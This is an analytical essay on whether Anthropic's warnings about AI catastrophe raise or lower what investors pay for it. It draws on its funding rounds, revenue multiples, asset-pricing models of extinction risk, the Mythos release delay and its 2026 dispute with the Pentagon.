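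Mythos's findings gave investors better evidence. It had discovered thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and the partners could test the model on their own code. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the company's caution justified.

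The delay is better evidence that Anthropic was careful, since a company that did not mind the risk would have started selling. But it lasted only nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards, at twice the price of its Opus models. The delay therefore looks like what CSET calls a reducible cost. Computing power was also scarce, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone in April even if it had wanted to. Other leading AI companies were soon restricting their most capable models increasingly too, according to a TIME article of 24 April summarised in CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

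Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the risk of hacking, which is much less severe than the risk of catastrophe. Even if investors rewarded that decision, they might not reward a warning about extinction.

### What happened to the price

The timing appears to support the view that markets reward warnings. Eight days after the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg reported that investors had offered to fund Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion, more than twice its February valuation. By the end of the month the company was considering offers above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026), and on 28 May it announced the round at a valuation of $965 billion.

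Its revenue was rising just as quickly:

| 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| 15 April, reported offers | about $800 billion | $30 billion | 26.7 |
| 28 May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |

Anthropic reported the $30 billion figure on 6 April, the day before it announced Mythos, so the announcement cannot have produced those sales. Investors offered almost the same price per dollar of revenue after the warning as before it, and by late May they were paying less. Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues reported in *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation* that revenue growth, especially in sales to large businesses, had impressed investors.

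Mythos may have had an effect even though the multiple stayed flat. Multiples often fall as a company grows, so without Mythos this one might have fallen sooner. Some investors may also have begun talks before 7 April. Even a sudden jump would have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced a danger and a much better product on the same day.

Critics who point to the money Anthropic has raised tend to confuse the claim that warnings raise the price with the weaker claim that they do not lower it. If only the weaker claim is true, Anthropic could raise just as much by saying nothing. The September Axios article makes the same mistake when it calls the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies, since some of the people it quotes were simply unconcerned about extinction. The multiple was nearly constant between February and April, which fits the weaker claim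 but does not support the stronger one.

Being known for a dangerous product also carries a risk. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Those companies kept selling their models, while Anthropic's stayed offline until the government relaxed the order about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own description of Mythos as too dangerous to release may have made officials quicker to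 act, though nobody has established that it did. Investors in the May round agreed on their price before the order, so that price does not reflect their reaction to it.

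## The view that investors ignore catastrophe and price its nearer consequences

Anthropic's revenue multiple hardly moved in the weeks around the Mythos announcement, perhaps because the investors who set it were not thinking about catastrophe. On this view, what a leader says about extinction affects the company's price only if it changes something more immediate, such as a contract or a law.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Axios then asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings firm S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. "No," he said, adding that they were not asking whether a company would end civilisation and that the question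 did not necessarily come up in his meetings. His answer covers only the people he meets, who might not include investors frightened enough to avoid AI companies.

### Dangers that hit one company

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Axios that he worried much less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that cost money. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Malek had noticed the warnings about catastrophe and found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger, but he didn't expect to lose money that way.

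Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion had to issue the government free shares amounting to 10% of the new total. The existing shareholders would be left with $900 billion. If a warning raised the chance of this from 5% to 15%, the share price should fall by about 1%. It would not need to fall if the government paid the full market price for its shares.

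A botched update or a government stake would hurt one company but not its rivals, so an investor who fears either has a reason to sell Anthropic and buy Alphabet. Warnings could therefore be costly even if no investor cares about extinction. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June left competitors' models on sale, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude also centered on one company.

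It is less clear that the warnings cause such losses. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, thought a government might try to nationalise any private company that developed transformative AI, to spread the benefits. A company whose leader downplayed the risk would face the same threat if it built the same system. The operational failures Malek describes depend on how well a company tests its products, and a leader who worries about catastrophe may test them more.

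Duncan Weldon described the market's other worries in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), two weeks after the Anthropic warnings. Investors had long feared that AI would not work well enough to repay the money spent on it. Early in 2026 they feared instead that it worked so well it would ruin software companies, whose shares plummeted. By September they worried about overvaluation, how much depended on a few companies, and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in customers who spend the money on the suppliers' products. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, so a disappointment could damage the whole economy.

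Software shares fell because investors sold quickly when they could see which companies AI would hurt. This is evidence against a cruder version of this view, in which investors can't take in bad news about what AI might do.

### Why indifference could be rational

An investor's fear that AI may kill everyone gives her no reason to prefer shares in a supermarket chain to shares in Anthropic. Both would be worthless if it did, so the better choice depends on ordinary matters such as profits and competition.

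An investor can't insure herself against extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Selling her Anthropic shares would not make the world safer, since someone else would buy them and the company would carry on. Refusing to buy new shares might deprive the company of some money, but not when other investors are waiting to buy them.

Disasters short of extinction give investors a reason to prefer one asset to another. Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) compares the after-inflation returns on shares and short-term government debt (bills) in economic crises. During the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year across nine countries, while bills gained 7.5% a year across eight. An investor who foresaw the Depression would have done better to sell shares and buy bills. The safer asset depends on the disaster, though. In the paper's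 five cases from the Second World War, bills lost 18% a year and shares 13.5%. Neither shares nor bonds would be safer in an extinction, because, as Chow and colleagues put it, both would return −100%.

They also describe a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which found that shares in American companies fell further if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Investors could apparently imagine a war that destroyed some companies and spared the rest.

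The case for investor indifference is limited because catastrophe risk includes mass death and loss of human control as well as extinction. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed 50 million people, stock markets would probably reopen, and the company that built the system would face lawsuits and a furious government. An investor who considers that more likely than extinction should care a great deal which laboratory is careless. She would still have little reason to care which chief executive sounds worried, unless she thinks the worry reflects how the company behaves.

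Investors may also be indifferent because extinction from AI doesn't feel frightening. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a cheap, abundant new kind of nuclear power that has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and development continues at great speed. Wiggins blames the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. People react strongly to vivid, emotive dangers, and less strongly to extinction by software because it is not vivid or emotive.

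Wiggins's explanation implies that the indifference could end suddenly. An investor who has reasoned that extinction can't affect her choice of shares should still think so after a frightening accident, but one who has merely never felt the danger might sell the next morning. A leader's reassurance could then become valuable for the first time.

### What a yearly risk of extinction does to a share price

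An investor who expects extinction has a reason to own less of everything, but not to swap one share for another. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who might all be dead soon would rather spend what they have, so borrowers must offer them more interest to persuade them to lend. In the standard models that Chow and colleagues survey, a risk of extinction works like extra impatience. Their simplest example starts with a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 2%, with 1% due to impatience and 1% to economic growth. A 1.1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 3.1%.

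The same reasoning applies to a share, which is a claim on future dividends. Let D be the company's yearly dividend now, g the yearly rate at which it grows, and r the yearly return that investors would want if extinction were impossible. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance that extinction comes in a given year if it has not come already. In t years the dividend will be D × e^(gt). Investors count each dollar of it as e^(−rt) dollars today because they have to wait, and the chance that anyone is alive to collect it is e^(−ht). Adding up all the future dividends gives

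price = D / (r + h − g)

as long as r + h is greater than g. A 20% chance of extinction over 20 years means an 80% chance of survival, so e^(−20h) = 0.8 and h is about 1.1%. Hubinger's estimate implies a similar figure, since a 10% chance over ten years works out at 1.05% a year.

Suppose two companies' shares would each cost $100 if there were no danger. Investors want a return three percentage points above the growth rate from the faster-growing company (r − g = 3%) and eight points above it from the slower-growing one (r − g = 8%).

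| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Faster-growing company (r − g = 3%) | Slower-growing company (r − g = 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 18% | $75.15 | $88.97 |
| 20% | $72.89 | $87.76 |
| Fall when belief moves from none to 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Fall when belief moves from 18% to 20% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

The faster-growing company loses more because its profits lie further in the future. Without the danger, dividends paid more than 20 years from now would make up 55% of its price, compared with 20% for the slower-growing company. Analysts call a company's value beyond the years they forecast in detail its terminal value. Semafor joked about the term in a mock list of risk factors for an AI company, which invites investors to consider the terminal value of its assets and includes an apology for the word.

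If a speech by Amodei moved investors' estimate from 18% to 20%, Anthropic's price would fall by about 3%. Meta's would fall by the same percentage if it had the same r − g, even though Zuckerberg disagrees with the speech.

The difference between the two columns could mislead anyone testing for an optimism premium. The leaders who warn most tend to run young companies whose profits are far off. If a warning lowered their share prices by 3%, and lowered the share price of an older technology company with a reassuring chief executive by 1.4%, investors would seem to have punished the leader who gave the warning, even though the gap came entirely from the younger companies' more distant profits.

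The formula assumes that the danger lasts forever. If it ended after 20 years, perhaps because engineers had learned to control the technology, the faster-growing company's shares would fall by 15% rather than 27%. The formula also assumes steady growth, which is a poor description of Anthropic. An analyst who takes r from bond yields may count the danger twice, because those yields should already include it. Chow and colleagues think that interest rates are a better guide to expectations about AI than share prices are. The prospect of extinction lowers share prices, but AI might also produce enormous profits if it goes well, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

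### AI shares as insurance against AI

An AI capable of ending humanity would probably also be capable of making its owners very rich. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) argues that the worlds in which AI raises living standards most are also the ones in which it seems most likely to kill everyone. The simple formula omits this link and treats catastrophe and wealth as unrelated.

Jones asks how much of that danger a society should accept. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used (he admits the risk figures are made up). Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

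How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption brings the same added satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If each doubling brings less satisfaction than the last, as economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, society should not run the AI at all in either case. An AI that also halved ordinary death rates would make much larger risks of extinction acceptable, so a person can believe the warnings and still want to fund the technology.

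Shareholders, however, take the danger as given and decide what to pay for shares, rather than making society's choice. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) applies Jones's link between growth and extinction to share prices. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline, and AI agents built the model, proved its results and wrote nearly all of the text. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that one of the three propositions, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The result about extinction does not rely on that proposition.

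In the model, a typical household can buy shares in listed companies, but much of AI is owned through founders' stakes and other private holdings that it can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can produce. If one happens and humanity survives, total consumption rises by half. But the household's share of it halves, mainly because AI has replaced its labour, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level at listed AI companies and 1.2 times at other listed companies.

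Under the model's assumed risk aversion, a household that has just lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much as before. An AI company's dividend has also grown 3.2 times, so it is worth about ten times as much to the household as it was before the singularity, while a non-AI company's dividend is worth about four times as much. Households therefore bid up AI shares as partial insurance against being displaced by AI.

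A singularity may also kill everyone, in which case no share pays anything. The model gives these prices per dollar of yearly dividend:

| Chance that a singularity is fatal | AI shares, if a singularity has a 0.5% yearly chance | Other shares, same chance | AI shares, if the yearly chance is 1% | Other shares, same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 11.1 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 24.8 | 12.9 |
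| 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Suppose a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year. Raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 20% then lowers the price of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by 10%. Per dollar of dividend, AI shares then cost 1.7 times as much as other shares, down from 2.0 times. The effect is large even though the yearly chance of extinction is only 0.2%, less than a fifth of the hazard in the earlier example, because extinction replaces the outcomes in which AI shares would have paid most.

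An investor who expects extinction therefore has some reason to prefer the supermarket to Anthropic. But under the model she has no reason to prefer Nvidia to Anthropic, since both are AI companies and would presumably lose in much the same way. The model does not include what their chief executives say.

Chen's figures also show how a frightening speech could raise AI share prices. Suppose it persuades investors that the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% instead of 0.5%, and that the chance of its being fatal is 20% instead of 5%. The yearly risk of extinction rises eightfold, yet AI shares rise from 15.0 to 20.5 times dividends, because investors' greater need for insurance against a singularity outweighs their greater fear of not surviving to collect it. This is a more rigorous version of the argument that warning of AI's danger advertises its power. It has the same weakness, because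 Zuckerberg's shareholders would gain along with Amodei's.

These results come from the model's assumptions, and the data check them only loosely. Chen's paper reports that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the gap reflects earnings growth and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies. The model is also of little use for understanding private funding rounds, because its household can't take part in them.

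### What each view predicts

The optimism premium would be zero if investors never thought about extinction, or if they applied the same discount to every AI company. But finding no effect would not prove that the premium is zero, because ordinary swings in a share price could hide a real penalty of 3%.

The predictions below assume that the companies have similar products and growth.

| Evidence | If reassurance pays | If warnings pay | If investors price only nearer consequences |
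|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding rounds | A warning leader's company loses backers or accepts a lower revenue multiple | The multiple rises after a warning by more than growth can explain | The multiple follows revenue and growth, and falls only if the warning costs the company contracts or brings government action against it |
| Prices across companies | Companies with reassuring leaders have higher multiples | Companies with warning leaders have higher multiples | Leaders' views explain none of the difference, although AI companies as a group may cost more than others |
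| Public filings | Buyers pay less after reading that AI may threaten humanity | Buyers pay more, taking the passage as a sign of power or care | Buyers pass over that passage and react to lawsuits, outages and new rules |
| Share price reactions | The warning leader's shares fall further than rivals' | The warning leader's shares rise further than rivals' | AI shares stay put or move together, unless the warning comes with news of a delay, a failure or a new law |

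## Did its warnings cost Anthropic money in private funding rounds?

If catastrophe warnings put investors off, Anthropic should have struggled to raise money or had to sell its shares cheaply. Amodei was alarmed about AI years before he helped found the company, and he led it through eight main funding rounds, lettered from Series A onward, before it listed.

Anthropic announced every amount in the table below except the Series D, and every valuation from the Series E onwards. The Series C valuation comes from Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, which notes that the company had very little revenue at the time. OODA Loop reported the Series D figures. The first two rounds have no multiple because Anthropic had no revenue yet. Anthropic (2026) said in February 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years earlier.

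| Round | Raised | Led by | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | not published | none | – |
| B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | not published | none | – |
| C, May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | $4.1 billion before the new money | very little | – |
| D, 2023–24 | $750 million | Menlo Ventures | $18.4 billion | not published | – |
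| E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | 61.5 |
| F, September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | $183 billion | over $5 billion | 36.6 |
| G, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| H, May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 20.5 |

Anthropic gave no revenue figure with the Series E. The $1 billion is its run-rate at the start of 2025, which it disclosed when it announced the Series F. Revenue had probably grown by March 2025, so Series E investors would have paid somewhat less than 61.5 times revenue.

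Anthropic's valuation rose at every round, but its multiple of run-rate revenue fell at every round for which it is known. Between the Series E and the Series H, the valuation rose about 16-fold and run-rate revenue about 47-fold. If investors had kept paying 61.5 times revenue, the May round would have valued Anthropic at $2.9 trillion. The reassurance view predicts a lower multiple for a company whose leader keeps warning about catastrophe, but multiples also fall for reasons unrelated to such warnings.

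### The first investors

The people who funded Anthropic's first two years mostly shared its founders' fears about AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Series A, whose other investors included Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Anthropic, 2021). Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, according to Anthropic. All three men were prominent funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could destroy humanity, so Amodei's worries probably helped attract these investors.

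But these two rounds raised only $704 million. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so the two rounds supplied about 0.5% of it. The rest had to come from investors with no particular commitment to the cause.

Those investors were hard to win over at first. Anj Midha, an early backer, introduced the founders to 22 venture capital firms and says 21 said no (20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) gives the same count). According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, most of them asked "what's GPT-3?", referring to the OpenAI language model that Amodei's team had built before leaving to start Anthropic. It also reports that the founders cut their fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million.

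An investor who had never heard of GPT-3 probably didn't turn Anthropic down out of fear of what later models might do. Still, Midha is recalling conversations from five years earlier, and he makes the people who invested look good. Firms also rarely tell founders all their reasons for refusing, and some may have found the talk of catastrophe odd without saying so. Accounts of this first round also conflict. According to Podcast Digest, Bankman-Fried and Amazon helped rescue it, but Anthropic's announcement lists neither.

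Tallinn has written that the founders could have raised as much from other investors, perhaps at a better valuation, but that he thinks they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape the company's early strategy. If so, Anthropic's convictions may have cost it money in 2021 even though no investor valued it lower because of them, since the founders chose sympathetic shareholders over a higher valuation. Tallinn has a reason to prefer this account. He was replying to a critic who suggested that his investment had helped to launch another dangerous laboratory, and that criticism is weaker if someone else would have invested instead.

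In the same exchange, Tallinn mentioned an acquaintance who had declined to invest partly because buying shares would signal approval. Warnings may therefore drive away some of the people who believe them, an effect that the usual argument about frightened investors leaves out. Tallinn also thought that technologists who doubt that their product will do more good than harm generally find it harder to raise money, although he believed well-known AI founders did not.

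### A frightened man at dinner

One investor has described being won over by Amodei's fear. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, describes a dinner in 2023, when Amodei was raising the Series D. As Amodei talked about the risks of AI, his body twisted, and "he was really emotionally showing how scared he was", the investor said. The investor thought language models would never succeed unless people could trust them, and so took the fear as a good sign. Amodei got the money while visibly frightened, although Hu and Ma found that accelerators penalised gloomy faces.

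This is a single anonymous anecdote, though, and the investor told it when Anthropic was worth about twenty times its Series D valuation. Anyone who decided not to invest after a similar dinner would not have been among the shareholders a reporter could call.

Menlo Ventures pushed for the Series D, according to OODA Loop, because it wanted a bigger stake before a larger round it expected later in 2024. It raised the money through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools several investors' cash for a single purchase. During the talks, The Information reported a valuation of $15 billion before the new money, more than three times that spring's. Between the two rounds, Amodei had signed the public statement on the risk of extinction. Investors were clearly still willing to back the company, but Clark had already noticed a "fervor" for generative AI companies in general, which would have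 raised Anthropic's valuation regardless of what Amodei signed.

Amazon supplied $4 billion and Google $2 billion of the $7.3 billion invested in Anthropic in about a year, according to The Decoder. Anthropic agreed to buy computing power from Amazon, and probably from Google, so both had less reason than a venture fund to mind Amodei's warnings.

Later investors publicly praised Anthropic's caution. When ICONIQ led the Series F, its partner Divesh Makan said the investment reflected "our belief in their values" and in the company's ability to shape "responsible AI". In February 2026, GIC's Choo Yong Cheen credited Anthropic with setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale". In May, the investors Anthropic quoted talked mostly about customers and technical progress, and only Neil Mehta of Greenoaks dwelt on the company's sense of mission. Companies choose the quotations in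 their own press releases, so these are weak evidence of why anyone invested. Even so, the praise was for safe products, which customers can value without thinking about extinction, and none of these investors mentioned catastrophe.

A few shareholders invested because of Anthropic's mission. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that three philanthropies, Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, invested a combined $5 million, which has grown about thirtyfold. Their stake is far too small to have affected the price.

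### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 is a better test, because the company stood to lose identifiable business by keeping to a principle. The Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On 15 February, three days after Anthropic announced its Series G, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were considering ending the relationship.

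The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to give way on its AI safeguards. The day before the deadline, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced a deal with OpenAI instead. The State and Treasury departments said they would also stop using Anthropic's products.

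Alberto Emprin, an investor who sided with Amodei, summarised the argument as a worry that a faulty model could get the wrong person killed. The dispute was not about catastrophe risk, but investors who dislike it when leaders warn of catastrophe presumably fear that those leaders will put principles before revenue, and Amodei had just done so.

The contract itself was small. Mathews gives its value as about $200 million, which Bloomberg put at roughly 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. Even if the whole $200 million came in every year, at February's multiple it would account for about $5.4 billion of a $380 billion valuation:

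$200 million × 27.1 ≈ $5.4 billion

The label could have done far more damage. On a broad reading, it would force every company that does business with the Pentagon to stop using Claude. If those companies supplied, say, a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing them would have cut Anthropic's valuation by $76 billion at the same multiple.

Mathews interviewed six investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but was disappointed that the two sides were airing national security matters in public. He also thought Anthropic should be realistic about adversaries who face fewer constraints. Emprin called Amodei "a kind of champion of ethics". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a net gain, with "contracts lost but millions of supporters won", and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it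 turned out to be a loss.

Russell criticized the stand but expected no real harm to the business, since it was "really just one contract". Hable's optimism had some early support. Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, and Anthropic said it had more sign-ups on the Monday after the deadline than on any day before.

None of the investors Mathews named was among the largest of Anthropic's roughly 270 shareholders, and the largest were more guarded. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, described Silicon Valley's biggest players as silent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the label, though, according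 to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Lightspeed and ICONIQ talked privately to Anthropic's executives, and some investors called their contacts in the Trump administration. Reuters was told that these conversations were about avoiding a ban that would cover all Pentagon contractors, so the investors were trying to limit the loss of customers.

### The price before and after

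Three months after the deadline, Anthropic announced the Series H at two and a half times the February valuation. ICONIQ co-led it and Lightspeed invested again. In May, Anthropic named six of the seven firms that had led or co-led the February round as investors in the new one. It did not name the seventh, Founders Fund, but the list was incomplete and a firm can skip a round for many reasons.

Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, so that part was not a new sign of confidence. The other $50 billion came from investors who had watched the dispute and could have declined to invest.

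The rise in the valuation slightly overstates what earlier shareholders gained, because Anthropic had issued more shares in the meantime. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the May round at $589.01 a share. It also lists a round whose investors match February's at $259.14. On those figures, someone who bought in February had made 127% on paper by the end of May. The listing price of $83 is not comparable, because by November the company had roughly ten times as many shares. Amazon, which had kept its distance in public, raised the value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to the company filing quoted in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

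The price might have risen further without the dispute. The multiple of revenue that investors paid fell from 27.1 in February to 20.5 in May. At February's multiple, $47 billion of revenue would have been worth about $1,276 billion, so if the dispute caused the entire fall, it cost Anthropic $311 billion in valuation.

The timing makes it hard to believe that the dispute frightened investors. By mid-April the supply-chain label was more than a month old, yet the reported offers of about $800 billion were 26.7 times the latest published run-rate. If investors had been frightened, the multiple should already have dropped. The true multiple may have been lower, because Anthropic had published that run-rate on 6 April and its revenue was climbing quickly. If the run-rate had reached $35 billion by the time of the offers, they were worth only about 23 times revenue. Even so, most of the rise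 in valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion came while the dispute was unresolved.

The dispute stayed unresolved for much longer. In late August a judge ordered the Pentagon to withdraw the label, ruling that it was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the administration, The Information reported. A month later a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and it still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Investors in the May round bought without knowing how the cases would go.

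### Investors who wanted him to stop

Some investors told Amodei that his message was hurting the company. In August 2026 The Information reported on a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, when the business was thriving but the public had a very low opinion of AI. One director proposed a charm offensive like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their boom years, emphasizing benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "That's what people have done in the past," he said, according to someone present. "The stakes here are more existential." That summer, during the football World Cup, Anthropic ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

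*How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports several complaints about Amodei. A fund manager who had met the company wished he would "stop scaring everyone" about existential risk. Some existing shareholders complained privately that his support for regulation was hurting Anthropic and the wider industry, and said they had little influence over him. One major investor called him "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO".

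These complaints are the best evidence that some investors think the warnings cost money. Yet some of them came from people who had bought Anthropic shares, and at least one of those people, a Silicon Valley investor, had seen the problem coming. Before investing, he wrote in his notes that the deal carried an unusual risk because he did not think Amodei actually cared about making money. He may have wanted a lower price to compensate, but with so many others keen to buy, he was in a poor position to get one.

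Amodei has sometimes given investors reason for the worry. While Anthropic was developing its Claude 4 models, researchers feared the models might be good at helping people make biological weapons. The company built filters to flag dangerous conversations, but they were expensive to run and often flagged harmless ones. When the finance team complained about the effect on profit margins, Amodei said the filters were necessary. But he has also compromised on other matters. Anthropic accepted money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates although he had written about using AI to weaken autocracies, and early in 2026 it dropped a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Given this record, an investor in Anthropic would probably expect Amodei's principles to reduce its profits somewhat, but not to stop it from competing.

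Investors have few ways to make Amodei change his tone. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, thinks investors still have "tremendous power" because the company must keep them happy if it wants to raise more money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, which limited that power for the time being, though the company had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing.

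An investor who dislikes Anthropic's warnings and cannot change them can offer less or stay away. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, discussed an investment with Amodei in Florida shortly after the Pentagon dispute but did not make one. The article gives no reason, and his brother is a large investor in OpenAI. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals, has not invested either.

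### Revenue or message?

Revenue explains most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Run-rate revenue went from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May, a pace that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented for a company of that size. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) listed runaway spending and shaky markets as the worries surrounding the February round. In *Anthropic*, a June analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) asked what could justify a valuation as high as $965 billion.

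Growth this fast can lower the multiple even if investors' long-term expectations stay the same. Suppose the investors who paid 27 times revenue in February, valuing Anthropic at $380 billion, thought its run-rate would eventually reach $200 billion. If it then reached $47 billion much sooner than they had expected, but they still thought it would stop at $200 billion, they would have little reason to pay much more than $380 billion. The multiple would fall to about 8. It fell only to 20.5, so investors must have become far more optimistic about Anthropic's future by May, during a spring when the company fought the Pentagon and withheld Mythos from general sale.

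Revenue growth, rather than a premium for optimism, probably explains why Anthropic's multiple was higher after Amodei's hopeful essay of October 2024 than after his gloomy essay of January 2026. The multiple was 61.5, the highest in the table, in the first round after the hopeful essay, and 27.1 in the round after the gloomy one. Between those rounds, revenue grew from about $1 billion to $14 billion, and multiples usually fall with growth on that scale. The multiple had also dropped to 36.6 by September 2025, months before the gloomy essay.

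### What a hidden discount would look like

A steady discount would leave no mark on any of these trends. Amodei's views were no secret in 2021, so investors may have been taking something off the price from the beginning. Suppose they have always valued Anthropic at 10% less than they would have under a more soothing leader:

| Round | Actual valuation | Valuation without the discount | Actual multiple | Multiple without the discount |
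|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $68.3 billion | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| F, September 2025 | $183 billion | $203 billion | 36.6 | 40.7 |
| G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $422 billion | 27.1 | 30.2 |
| H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $1,072 billion | 20.5 | 22.8 |

Anthropic's valuations grow and its multiples fall at the same rates with or without the discount. Nobody outside the negotiations could therefore tell from the published figures whether investors had applied the discount.

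Existing shareholders would bear the loss, because Anthropic could still raise the cash it wanted by selling a larger stake. In May it sold about 6.7% of the company for $65 billion. Without the discount, it would have needed to sell only 6.1%. The new investors would have received shares worth $72.2 billion, so the founders, employees and earlier backers would have lost $7.2 billion. Over the last four rounds, the losses would add up to about $12.4 billion.

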